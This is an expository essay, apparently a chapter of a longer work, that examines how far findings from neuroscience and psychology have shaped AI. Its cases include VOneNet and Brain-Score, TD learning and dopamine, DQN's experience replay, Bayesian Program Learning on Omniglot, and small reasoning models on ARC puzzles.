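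*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested the simulated V1 in front of a small three-layer network, using a stricter set of attacks. The simulated V1 protected the network slightly, but far less than adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on attacked images. The researchers then replaced the simulated V1 with wavelets, a standard set of mathematical filters not fitted to neurons. Some noise seemed to be essential in both designs, but with wavelets, plain random noise protected the network better than noise modelled on neurons.

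*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reached a conclusion closer to the original one. It compared filters whose properties were drawn from real cells with filters whose properties were spread evenly over the same kinds of values, and found that the improvement required the match to biology. The researchers switched off the noise for this comparison and tested common image damage such as blur. Both results can be right if realistic filters help with common damage and noise of almost any kind helps against attacks.

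None of these experiments compared the networks with people. Networks' errors on blurred images, or on images altered to fool them, count as a problem because people already handle such images well, so VOneNet was catching up with human vision, not overtaking it.

### More accurate but less like a brain

Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, applies the usual test of similarity to the brain. It fits a weighted sum of a network's activity to predict each neuron's response to a picture, then tests the predictions on pictures that weren't used in the fitting.

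For several years, networks better at recognising objects also scored higher on this test. DiCarlo's hope that engineering and neuroscience would advance together rested partly on that trend. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the trend had reversed.

They tested 135 networks against recordings from two monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the region that Muzellec and Kar also studied. Each monkey saw 14 photographs, shown repeatedly in different positions to map which parts of a picture made the neurons respond. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be worse at predicting the neurons' responses. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted them no better than another with 74.3%. The neurons responded strongly to faces, objects and things associated with faces, while in the most accurate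 networks, the units that best matched the neurons often responded to the background.

The 2025 paper by Linsley and colleagues puts the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained around half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Below that level, networks with better accuracy and more training data were also more brain-like. Above it, no design choice that the researchers examined explained the differences in how brain-like the networks were, including whether a network was convolutional or a transformer.

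Researchers found a similar pattern when they compared networks with people. In an online game called ClickMe, players highlighted the parts of a picture they thought mattered for recognising the object. As networks became more accurate, the pixels that influenced their answers overlapped less with the parts players chose. Some networks relied on watermarks or the background.

So the networks that outperformed the five people on ImageNet did not do so by becoming more like a visual cortex. But a network can be accurate without giving up human-like vision. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks with an additional penalty for relying on different parts of the image from those that ClickMe players had highlighted. These networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others, without losing accuracy at recognising objects.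 The evidence about neurons comes from only two monkeys, and the researchers had chosen the recording sites because they responded to faces, so other parts of the visual system might give a different result.

### Can a score measure brain-likeness?

Linsley and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that a model is similar to the brain. Bowers and colleagues argue that a high score may not show this, and Muzellec and Kar's reverse test gives a similar reason for doubt.

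Bowers and colleagues support their argument with an experiment using representational similarity analysis, another common way to compare a network with a brain. Researchers measure how differently the network responds to the two pictures in each pair, do the same for the brain, and check whether the two sets of differences match. The experimenters trained a network to classify photographs by small patches of pixels they had added. When they chose the positions of the patches carefully, this network was as similar to a monkey's cortex as a normally trained network was, even though it was recognising patches and the monkey was not.

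Bowers and colleagues also criticise the data behind Brain-Score. At the time, its scores for the inferior temporal cortex came from five studies that used only three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of images. The correlation between its two tests of V1 was 0.42. One network ranked in the top ten on the first test and below 110th on the second.

Some researchers prefer to test neural networks with controlled experiments from psychology, which change one thing at a time, such as an object's texture, to see whether people and networks respond in the same way. They argue that, by this standard, networks explain almost none of what psychologists know about human vision.

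The journal published their paper with replies from other researchers. Wichmann and colleagues (2023) agreed that networks fail many psychological tests, but pointed out that some newer networks favour shape over texture about as much as people do. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, wanted to keep deep learning and change the tasks, so that networks have to understand scenes and prepare actions as animals do. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) valued networks because one type of model can cover many psychological phenomena. The older psychological models that Bowers and colleagues prefer explain particular experiments but can't take a photograph as input.

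In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues wrote that everyone agreed networks would play an important role in modelling vision. The remaining dispute is mostly about what counts as evidence that a network works like a brain. On that point their criticism seems right, because the pixel-patch network shows that a network can score highly without using the brain's method. This result also weakens the case that brain-like networks caused the progress after 2012, since that case depends heavily on such scores.

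Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The patterns of activity that the networks shared were also the ones that best matched scans of people's brains. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these patterns hardly changed its similarity to the brain. Such different networks probably develop the same brain-like patterns because those patterns are useful for processing natural images, not because engineers copied anything from the brain.

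### Teaching networks which things are alike

Engineers can also borrow from people's behaviour rather than the brain's structure. Muttenthaler and colleagues, including Lampinen, used human judgements of similarity to address a weakness in existing networks, which are good at fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but poor at broad ones. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because their colours, textures or backgrounds were similar.

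Psychologists measure similarity by showing someone three pictures and asking for the odd one out. The researchers had 4.7 million such answers from 12,340 people, covering pictures of 1,854 objects. That is a lot of answers but few pictures, so they used a network as an intermediary:

1. They took a large network that had learned from captioned images, and adjusted its output to match the human answers. Its agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. Because people often disagree with each other, the most that any model could reach was about 67%.
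2. This "teacher" then judged ten million new sets of three ImageNet photographs.
3. They trained other networks further on the teacher's judgements, including how confident it was in each.

To test the results, they collected new judgements from 473 people. On sets of three pictures from broadly different categories, the original networks chose the same odd one out as most people 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After the additional training, the networks agreed with the majority 66% to 69% of the time. An individual person agreed with the majority 62% of the time.

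So the networks predicted the group's answer better than a typical member did, probably for the same reason as in judgmental bootstrapping. But the correct answer here was whatever most people chose, so the networks' advantage was in matching the majority rather than in seeing.

The training also helped with tasks that have independent right answers. When the networks had to learn each category from a single labelled example, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy also improved when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures, such as other breeds of dog. On a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

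Some of this improvement could have come from imitating a stronger network rather than from the human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared one of their networks with a version without the human alignment, and found that the unaligned version relied more on superficial features of style. When the two disagreed about which picture was the odd one out, every person in the study sided more often with the aligned network. The human judgements therefore changed what the network learned, although this comparison doesn't show how much of the extra accuracy they account for.

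People still outperform networks on the difficult photographs, which is why researchers use them to test networks. People are also good at learning from one example, but Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test people on those tasks. They warn that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions, so a network that agreed perfectly with people might not be the most useful one.

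## Learning from reward and replaying memories

The other standard example of AI borrowing from research on animals is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, with winning as its reward. The original findings came from watching animals behave, and brain recordings mattered only later.

### Learning from surprise

In the early 1900s Ivan Pavlov found that a dog would salivate at the sound of a metronome if the sound had often come just before food. This kind of learning is called conditioning. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin showed that it depends on more than events occurring together. He taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, then began presenting a light along with the noise before each shock. The rats learned little fear of the light, because they could already predict the shock from the noise and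 the light gave them no new information.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule. In slightly simplified form, it is:

change in V = α(λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly the animal expects the outcome after a cue, and ΣV is the total for all the cues present. λ is the size of the actual outcome, and α is the learning rate. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, the V of a new noise rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first shock. It rises by only 0.09 after the second, because that shock is a little less surprising. When the light is added, the noise's V is already close to 1, so the shock is hardly surprising and the light's V stays near 0.

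The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it fails to predict some of what animals learn. Once a dog has learned that the metronome means food, a light that comes before the metronome can also make the dog salivate, even if no food ever follows the light. Under the rule, the dog should expect nothing from the light.

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, solves this by comparing each prediction with the next one:

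δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the learner expects from its present situation, and V(s′) is the total it expects from the next one. r is any reward it receives on the way, and γ makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. δ is the prediction error.

Suppose a program assigns a value of 0.5 to its situation. It makes a move, gets no reward, and reaches a situation with a value of 1. With γ at 0.9, δ is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program raises the value of the earlier situation by 0.04, to 0.54.

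The program has learned something without receiving a reward, just as a traveller who misses a connection can revise her expected arrival time before she gets home. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever tends to come before it, in this case from the food to the metronome and then to the light.

### The algorithm and the dopamine neurons

Richard Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Andrew Barto developed TD learning between the late 1970s and 1988. They knew the conditioning experiments well and considered whether neurons could carry out their learning rules. But Gershman doubts that the experiments gave them the algorithm. He notes that their 1981 paper on conditioning and their 1990 chapter relied on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used TD learning. If the data had pointed strongly to the algorithm, he argues, they should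 have found it by 1981. In the years between, they worked out what problem a machine that learns from reward has to solve, and the solution then gave them a better model of animal learning.

This shows that the data weren't enough, but Sutton and Barto may still have needed them. Sutton had studied psychology, and he and Barto trace TD learning in their textbook partly to the psychologists' idea that a cue such as the metronome can become rewarding in itself. When γ is 0, the TD rule has much the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's. But Arthur Samuel's draughts program had used a similar update in the 1950s, apparently without drawing on animal research. The findings seem to have influenced TD learning but probably weren't essential to it.

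The evidence from brains came later. Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical involved in motivation and learning, while the monkeys received drops of juice. In 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed how closely the neurons' activity resembled δ:

- When juice arrived unexpectedly, the neurons fired in a burst. Here r is 1 and the monkey expected 0, so δ is 1.
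- After the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. The signal raises the monkey's expectations, which makes δ positive, and the juice then only confirms them.
- When the juice failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment it was due. Here r is 0 and the monkey expected 1, so δ is −1.

TD learning had produced a strong backgammon program before the discovery about dopamine, so that discovery can't have contributed to the program's success. Gerald Tesauro of IBM began training the program, TD-Gammon, in the early 1990s by having it play against itself. In 1993 it finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games.

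### Convergence

The dopamine result is a case of convergence, since neuroscientists found in the brain something that engineers already had. Gershman thinks such discoveries are most useful when existing tests can't show which of several algorithms is best. Engineers can then also compare the algorithms with the brain, though he warns against reducing this comparison to a single number to maximise. The same objection applies to Brain-Score.

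His own example is the randomness in neurons' responses. Researchers have proposed that this randomness helps the brain explore, consider a range of possibilities, or avoid settling too early on a mediocre solution. These proposals all came from engineering. Chips that compute with random spikes, as neurons do, can use far less energy, but it isn't yet clear which biological details matter for their performance.

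Distributional reinforcement learning is a clearer example. Ordinary TD learning predicts the average reward. If an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, TD learning comes to value it at 5, the same as an action that always gives 5. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind published an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of possible rewards, and it played Atari video games better than earlier programs.

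A system can learn such a range by using many predictors that differ in how fast they learn from good and bad surprises. In this example, a predictor that learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones settles at 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, so together they show that the reward varies.

In 2020 Dabney and colleagues, including neuroscientists at Harvard, reported this pattern in recordings from mice. Some dopamine neurons responded to a middling reward as if it were better than expected, and others as if it were worse. If all the neurons had been computing the same average, they should have responded the same way. The researchers knew what to look for because of the algorithm, which fits Gershman's view that principles don't simply emerge from recordings. But people looking for a particular pattern are more likely to find it, so this is somewhat weaker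 support for the idea than if two groups had reached it independently.

### Replay in the brain

TD learning as described so far uses each experience once and then discards it, whereas brains appear to reuse experiences. The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular spot. When a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in order. In the 1990s Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells that had fired together on the track tended to do so again while the rat slept. Later recordings showed place cells replaying whole routes in sequence, sometimes backwards, and several times faster than the rat had run them.

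In 1995 McNaughton, James McClelland and Randall O'Reilly proposed a reason why a brain might do this. They had noticed a problem in artificial neural networks. If a network that has learned about many birds and fish is then trained intensively on the fact that penguins swim and can't fly, it learns about penguins but loses some of what it knew about other animals. If the penguin facts are mixed in with the old examples, the network learns them more slowly but keeps its earlier knowledge.

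According to their theory of complementary learning systems, the brain avoids the problem by having two kinds of memory. The hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns general knowledge slowly. The hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex a little at a time, mixed with others.

### DeepMind's Atari player

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It received only the picture on the screen and the score. It learned to predict the total future reward for each possible joystick action, using an update much like the one above.

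Consecutive frames of a video game are almost identical, which makes them poor training material. If the ball in *Breakout* stays on the left of the screen for a while, a network that learns only from the latest frames may get worse at handling balls on the right. DQN therefore kept its last million experiences in a replay memory and drew 32 of them at random for each update.

The team tested what this memory contributed by training the program on five games with and without it, for a fifth of the usual training time.

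| Game | Best score with replay | Best score without replay |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 317 | 10 |
| *Enduro* | 1,006 | 142 |
| *River Raid* | 7,447 | 2,868 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,894 | 1,003 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,089 | 373 |

The replay memory was clearly important to DQN. But in 2016 Mnih and colleagues replaced it by running many copies of a game at once, which no animal can do. This made the experiences arriving at any moment varied, and the new system outperformed DQN without storing any. Replay was one way of supplying the varied experience the network needed.

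To compare DQN with people, the researchers had a professional games tester practise each game for about two hours and then play it with the sound off. They scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and the tester's score was 100%. In *Breakout*, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, or 1,327% on this scale. DQN reached at least 75% in 29 of the 49 games and beat the tester in more than 20.

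The program scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before reaching the first reward. A program that learns from rewards can learn little if it never reaches one.

DQN had also practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, so more experience could explain much of its advantage over someone with two hours' practice. In 2021 a later program, EfficientZero, played each of 26 games for only two hours, and its median score was above the human level. It also used replay, but combined it with a search method derived from AlphaGo Zero's, so its results can't be attributed to replay alone.

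### Where experience replay came from

The 2015 paper calls experience replay "biologically inspired" and cites the theory of complementary learning systems. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique under the same name by 1992, before Wilson and McNaughton's recordings and the theory. Lin considered it wasteful for a robot to learn from each experience only once, because gathering experiences takes time and may damage the robot. DeepMind's first paper on the Atari player, in 2013, credited his work and justified replay in engineering terms.

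So the engineering idea doesn't seem to have come from the theory or recordings that DeepMind later cited. Brain research may still have encouraged DeepMind to use it. Hassabis, who co-wrote the paper, had studied patients with damage to the hippocampus before he co-founded the company, which would have given him good reason to take seriously an old technique for reusing memories.

DQN's replay also resembles the brain's only loosely. A rat replays the moments of a route in order, while DQN drew single moments at random to break up their order.

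### Learning what no reward required

Rats can also learn things that bring them no reward at the time. In experiments that Hugh Blodgett began in 1929 and Edward Tolman later developed, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the food or water they needed. Tolman called this latent learning. In some experiments, rats with damage to the hippocampus did not show it, though other kinds of latent learning seem not to need the hippocampus.

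Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that AI systems mostly lack this ability. A language model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may be able to answer whom Plato taught, but not who taught Aristotle. It can answer both questions if the sentence is in its input. Training stored the information, but in a form that suits only the first question.

McClelland co-wrote the study, and its remedy resembles the fast-learning half of his 1995 theory. The researchers trained two sets of networks from scratch. Both learned by adjusting their weights, as usual, but one set also received a few past episodes in its input, usually a relevant one mixed with irrelevant ones. The researchers chose these episodes, a setup they call an oracle, so the networks didn't have to retrieve them from memory.

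One test used facts about 1,000 invented things, such as that one is fiercer than another. The networks saw 20,000 facts stated in one direction and all but 200 of them in reverse. When tested on the 200 missing reversals, the ordinary networks scored close to zero, while those with retrieved episodes did very well. The results were similar on a test with secret codes, in which some symbols appeared in a code's definition but never in a message that used it. The ordinary networks could recite the definition, and could use it if it was in front of them, but couldn't encode a message with those symbols from memory.

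Lampinen and colleagues also built a version of Tolman's mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects. During training, the agents had to find 15 of them and often passed the other five. When the researchers sent them to those five, agents with retrieved episodes succeeded significantly more often than those without, but still far less often than with the objects they had practised finding. In one version, the researchers also had to choose episodes that began at or near the agent's current position, which gave the agent a lot of help. Retrieval helped only a little on a fourth test, which covered facts and logical inferences written in more natural text.

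Good control experiments show that the benefit came from what the retrieved episodes contained. Retrieving irrelevant episodes didn't help, and neither did giving the ordinary networks more text in each training step. The networks also had to learn how to use the episodes. Without training examples in which a fact and its reversal appeared together, their score on the missing reversals fell to about 12%, even with retrieval.

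The study compared networks only with other networks. People can usually reverse a fact like the one about Plato, so the memory brought the networks closer to an ability people already have. Real systems would also have to find the right episode among millions. The study excluded this problem by design, and people don't always solve it either.

Engineers were already using retrieval before this study. Since 2020 many language models have looked up documents and added them to their input, and Lampinen and colleagues accept that their result at some level restates the fact that this helps. They add an explanation of why it should help most when a task needs information that the model did not have to store in a usable form to do well in training. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* likewise presents the study as a way to understand where models fail.

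### Planning with a cognitive map

Tolman proposed that his rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze, which they could use to reach any goal. An ordinary reinforcement learner has no such map, so if it has learned which way to turn for food, it usually has to be retrained to find water.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, built a planner around this idea. During random exploration, it learns to represent each situation as a point in a space and each action as a step in some direction. To plan, it repeats a short procedure:

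1. It takes the difference between the goal and its present position on the map.
2. It scores each action by how far the action would take it in that direction, and rules out actions that aren't possible.
3. It adds some random noise to the scores and picks the highest.
4. It imagines having taken that step and starts again from the new position.

Suppose the goal is three steps east and one north. East scores 3, north 1, south −1 and west −3. Without noise, the planner goes east first, but with enough noise it sometimes starts north, so it produces several routes to choose from. A new goal changes only the difference in the first step, so the planner doesn't need retraining.

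The map and the noise both have counterparts in neuroscience. When a rat rests, its place cells sometimes trace out varied routes to a place the rat is about to visit, including detours around new barriers. With a simulated rat's map and a fairly high level of noise, the planner produced routes that looked much like the recorded ones. The comparison was by eye, so it shows that the mechanism could produce such routes but doesn't establish that rats use it.

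In a second test, the planner and three standard search algorithms looked for the five shortest paths between two points in random networks of up to 160 points. The standard algorithms always found the best paths. The planner's paths were close to the best in small networks and slightly worse in large ones, but it visited far fewer points to produce its first path and had no delay when the goal changed. This count excludes the 1,000 exploratory walks it had already learned from. The planner would be worth using where goals change often and the network stays the same.

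The planner did beat its rivals on the third test, which was to break a silhouette down into a set of small blocks. Neuroscientists had previously given people this puzzle while recording their brain activity. The planner learned from silhouettes made of five blocks and then solved ones made of eight. When each method could make fewer than 20 attempts, the planner succeeded substantially more often than random removal, a reinforcement learner, a method called model predictive control and its own predecessor, which lacked noise.

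It is harder to say how much of this success came from findings about the brain. In the silhouette task, the map was the picture itself, and the planner in effect learned to check which blocks fit inside the remaining shape. Lin and colleagues also gave it their own rule, which favoured blocks covering squares that stick out, because those squares leave fewer choices. They report that this kind of weighting substantially improved performance. The rule comes from reasoning about the puzzle, so an engineer could have added it without knowing about place cells.

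The planner was compared only with other programs, so these results don't show that it outperforms people. Its intended advantage is efficiency. Graz University of Technology (2026), where two of the researchers work, announced that the planner uses significantly less energy than multi-layer neural networks or large language models. The paper's evidence for this is mainly the design, which needs only simple calculations and learning rules that suit low-power chips. The paper compares the planner with others on visited points, delays and success rates, but not on energy use.

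Liu (2026) reports in *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法* that the team describes the work as early and doesn't intend it to replace large language models. The team sees uses in robots and self-driving cars that have to plan on the spot with little power. Griffiths's argument favours copying the brain in such settings. A fair test there would give the planner and its rivals the same chip and battery.

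## Learning a concept or rule from a few examples

DQN practised each Atari game for the equivalent of 38 days, but people can often learn from very little. Someone who has seen one electric scooter can usually recognise another, even if it is a different colour, and could probably sketch one or point to its handlebars. Psychologists call learning a category from a single example one-shot learning.

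People may learn from a few examples partly because they see a new thing as an arrangement of familiar parts, such as wheels and a handlebar. They also have some idea of how it works or how someone made it, which helps them tell which differences matter. And earlier learning makes later learning easier. In an experiment Linda Smith and colleagues reported in 2002, 17-month-old children learned made-up names for groups of objects with the same shape. Afterwards the children expected other new names to go with shape too, so they could learn more from a single example.

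### A program that works out the pen strokes

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, built all of these ideas into a program that learns handwritten characters, using a method they called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). They collected drawings of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems into a dataset called Omniglot, with both the pen movements and the finished images.

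BPL represents a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. To invent a new character, it goes through these steps:

1. It chooses how many strokes the character has, and how many simple pen movements make up each stroke.
2. It picks the movements from a library that it learned from 30 alphabets. Some movements are more likely to follow others.
3. It decides where each stroke begins, which can be a fresh spot or somewhere on an earlier stroke.
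4. It draws the character with small random variations, like those in a person's handwriting.

To learn a character from an image, BPL works backwards. It searches for instructions that could have produced the image, and scores each candidate using Bayes' rule:

score = P(instructions) × P(image | instructions)

The first probability is how common such instructions are, judging by the 30 alphabets. The second is how likely they are to produce this image. Suppose the image is a plus sign. Two long strokes that cross might have a first probability of 0.01 and a second of 0.5, for a score of 0.005. Four short strokes that meet in the middle might fit the image slightly better, at 0.6, but people rarely draw that way, so the first probability might be 0.0001. Their score is 0.00006, so BPL rates the two long strokes much higher.

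To find another example of the character, BPL adjusts its best sets of instructions to fit each candidate image and picks the one they fit best.

### People, BPL and neural networks

In the main test, forty people saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. BPL and several neural networks took the same test.

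| | Error rate after training on 30 alphabets | After training on 5 alphabets (two sets) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| BPL without some of its earlier learning | 11.0% | |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% | |
| Convolutional network built for this task | 8.0% | |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| Hierarchical deep network | 34.8% | |

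BPL made slightly fewer errors than people. But *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), by the same three researchers, notes that the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so people can probably do better than a 4.5% error rate. It seems fairer to call the result a tie.

The ablations suggest that both the parts and the earlier learning mattered. BPL did no better than a standard network when it was limited to one stroke per character, but this is a harsh test because many characters are hard to draw well that way. For this task, Lake and colleagues inferred the value of modelling the pen's movements from BPL's lead over the networks, but the networks also differed from BPL in many other ways.

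The results with five alphabets are the best evidence for the ideas borrowed from research on human cognition. Most people know only one or a few alphabets. When trained on just five, BPL remained about as accurate as before, while the standard network's errors nearly doubled. This fits Griffiths's argument about limits.

BPL could also draw new versions of a character. Judges saw nine versions drawn by nine people next to nine drawn by BPL, and tried to pick out the machine's. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and only three of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. When BPL lacked some of its earlier learning, judges identified its drawings 80% of the time. When judges could watch the strokes appear, they were right 59% of the time, and 71% when the researchers scrambled what BPL had learned about the order and direction of strokes.

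BPL still captures less of a character's structure than people do. For example, it doesn't explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines, or optional features such as the bar across a 7. Its designers also built in the fact that characters are made from pen strokes, which doesn't help with learning other kinds of concepts, such as scooters.

### Networks that learned to learn

More training improved neural networks' performance on the test. In meta-learning, engineers train a network on tens of thousands of small one-shot problems, so that it gets better at learning from one example. By 2017 one such network had an error rate of 1.5% on characters from the same alphabet, lower than the rates for both people and BPL. Its builders had quadrupled the number of training characters by rotating the originals, and had also added random distortions.

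Lake and colleagues tested another leading method, prototypical networks, without these extra characters. Its error rate was 13.7% with 30 alphabets and about 30% with five. Many published results had looked better partly because researchers used an easier test, in which the characters came from different alphabets.

In 2021, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* still credited BPL with the best previous result on the hardest version of the test, without extra training characters. By 2024, *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* described deep networks as close to optimal at one-shot classification. So networks can now do the recognition task well without BPL's built-in strokes. These results don't show whether one network can also draw, trace and invent characters as BPL does, and as of 2019 no network had been applied to all of these tasks.

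*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which Lake wrote with Gershman and others, suggested that engineers could also combine BPL's principles with neural networks. In 2023 Lake and Marco Baroni did this with one principle, recombining familiar parts. They trained a standard transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages, changing the meanings of the words each time. If "dax" meant a red circle, "zup" a yellow one and "dax fep" three red circles, the network had to work out that "zup fep" meant three yellow circles.

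Twenty-five people learned a similar language from 14 examples. Their answers followed its rules about 81% of the time and the network's about 82%, which makes this comparison another tie. The network was not meant to get everything right, because its training also included typical human mistakes. It failed completely on some standard tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentences than those in its training. The result shows that engineers can build a finding about people into a network's training tasks without changing its structure.

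### Puzzles based on what infants know

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The answer counts only if every square is right.

Chollet wanted to test how well a solver learns something new, so he tried to make the puzzles depend on as little education as possible. He used research on core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that infants seem to be born with or develop very early. In a 1992 study, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues found that four-month-old infants looked longer at a ball that seemed to have fallen through a solid shelf, as if this surprised them. ARC puzzles assume this kind of knowledge about objects, along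 with simple counting, geometry and goals, but require no reading or facts about the world.

Here is a small puzzle in the same style. The letters are coloured squares, the dots are empty squares and the Xs are a grey bar.

| Example 1: before | Example 1: after | Example 2: before | Example 2: after | Test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| · R · · | · · · · | G · · · | · · · · | · · Y · | · · · · |
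| · · · · | · · · · | · · · · | · · · · | · · B · | · · · · |
| · · · · | · R · · | · · · · | · · · · | · · · · | · · Y · |
| X X X X | X X X X | · · · · | G · · · | · · · · | · · B · |
| · · · · | · · · · | X X X X | X X X X | X X X X | X X X X |

In the first example, the red square might have moved down two rows or fallen until it landed on the bar. In another, the green square moves down three rows, so falling is the better explanation. The test adds a second square. A program with the rule "put each coloured square just above the bar" would try to put both in the same place, while people who expect objects to be solid will stack them.

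Chollet used findings about infants to design the test but left engineers free to solve it however they liked. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (2021), argued that engineers should build this knowledge into the machines, so that AI systems start with a core understanding of objects, space, time, causes and people. They thought learning from a blank slate makes the task harder than it needs to be.

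Johan Sokrates Wind, who won the first ARC contest in 2020, used a fairly similar approach. He hand-coded over a hundred grid operations, such as picking out objects or reflecting them, and his program searched for combinations that fitted the examples. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles.

People do much better, though by how much depends on who takes the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people online, who on average solved 64% of the public evaluation puzzles within three attempts.

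### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues described a small network in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* and justified its design by reference to the brain. The network had 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, while large language models have billions.

The network has a fast module that works on details and a slow module that sets the overall direction. In the tested version, the fast module updates twice while the slow module stays fixed, and then the slow module updates once. After two of these cycles, the network produces an answer. An outer loop then repeats the process from where it stopped, up to 16 times. During training, the network gets a correction after each pass through the outer loop.

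Wang and colleagues gave a biological reason for almost every part of their network. They noted that higher areas of the brain work more slowly than lower ones, and that the brain has many feedback connections. They based the corrections in the outer loop on the idea that brain rhythms control when learning happens. The network can also stop early, which they based on the difference between automatic and deliberate thinking. To save memory during training, they calculated corrections from only the last update of each module, and argued that a brain probably doesn't store its full history of activity either.

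They also compared the trained network with recordings from mice. Activity in the slow module varied in about three times as many independent ways as in the fast one, and the equivalent ratio between higher and lower areas of mouse cortex was about 2.25. An untrained network showed no such difference. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the resemblance helped the network solve puzzles.

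The network scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, a much larger OpenAI model. It learned from about 1,000 puzzles and no other text or images, though the researchers also created up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle by rotating it, reflecting it or changing its colours.

### What ARC Prize found when it removed parts

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs contests on these puzzles, tested the network on hidden ones. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the network solved 32% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, at a cost of $1.48 per puzzle, and 2% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small network but didn't regard the second as meaningful progress.

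It then replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else the same. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of the original, even though nobody had tuned it for the task. The original also did more computation, which may explain some of the gap. So the two-speed design, the main idea from neuroscience, contributed little.

The outer loop mattered much more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in a single pass.

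The biological ideas may still have been useful, because Wang and colleagues had biological reasons for the outer loop too. But the loop also had a precedent in engineering. ARC Prize points out that it resembles the Universal Transformer, a 2018 network that passes its output through the same layers repeatedly and learns when to stop. Later work also attributes the network's success to repetition. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), the two-speed network and other repeating designs got steadily closer to the solution over 16 steps, while a plain transformer still had more than 30 squares wrong.

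ARC Prize also found that most of the network's score came from training on the example pairs of the puzzles it was later tested on. The rules allowed this because the answers to the test grids stayed hidden. When ARC Prize trained the network on those examples alone, without the about 560 other puzzles used in the full version, it scored 31% instead of 41%.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) suspected that the biological arguments for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model made it harder to understand. Her Tiny Recursive Model keeps the repetition without the biological justification. Its single small network stores a current answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the process. On this view, the earlier model's slow module simply stored the answer, and its fast module stored the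 notes.

| | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 7 million |
| Networks | Two, with four layers each | One, with two layers |
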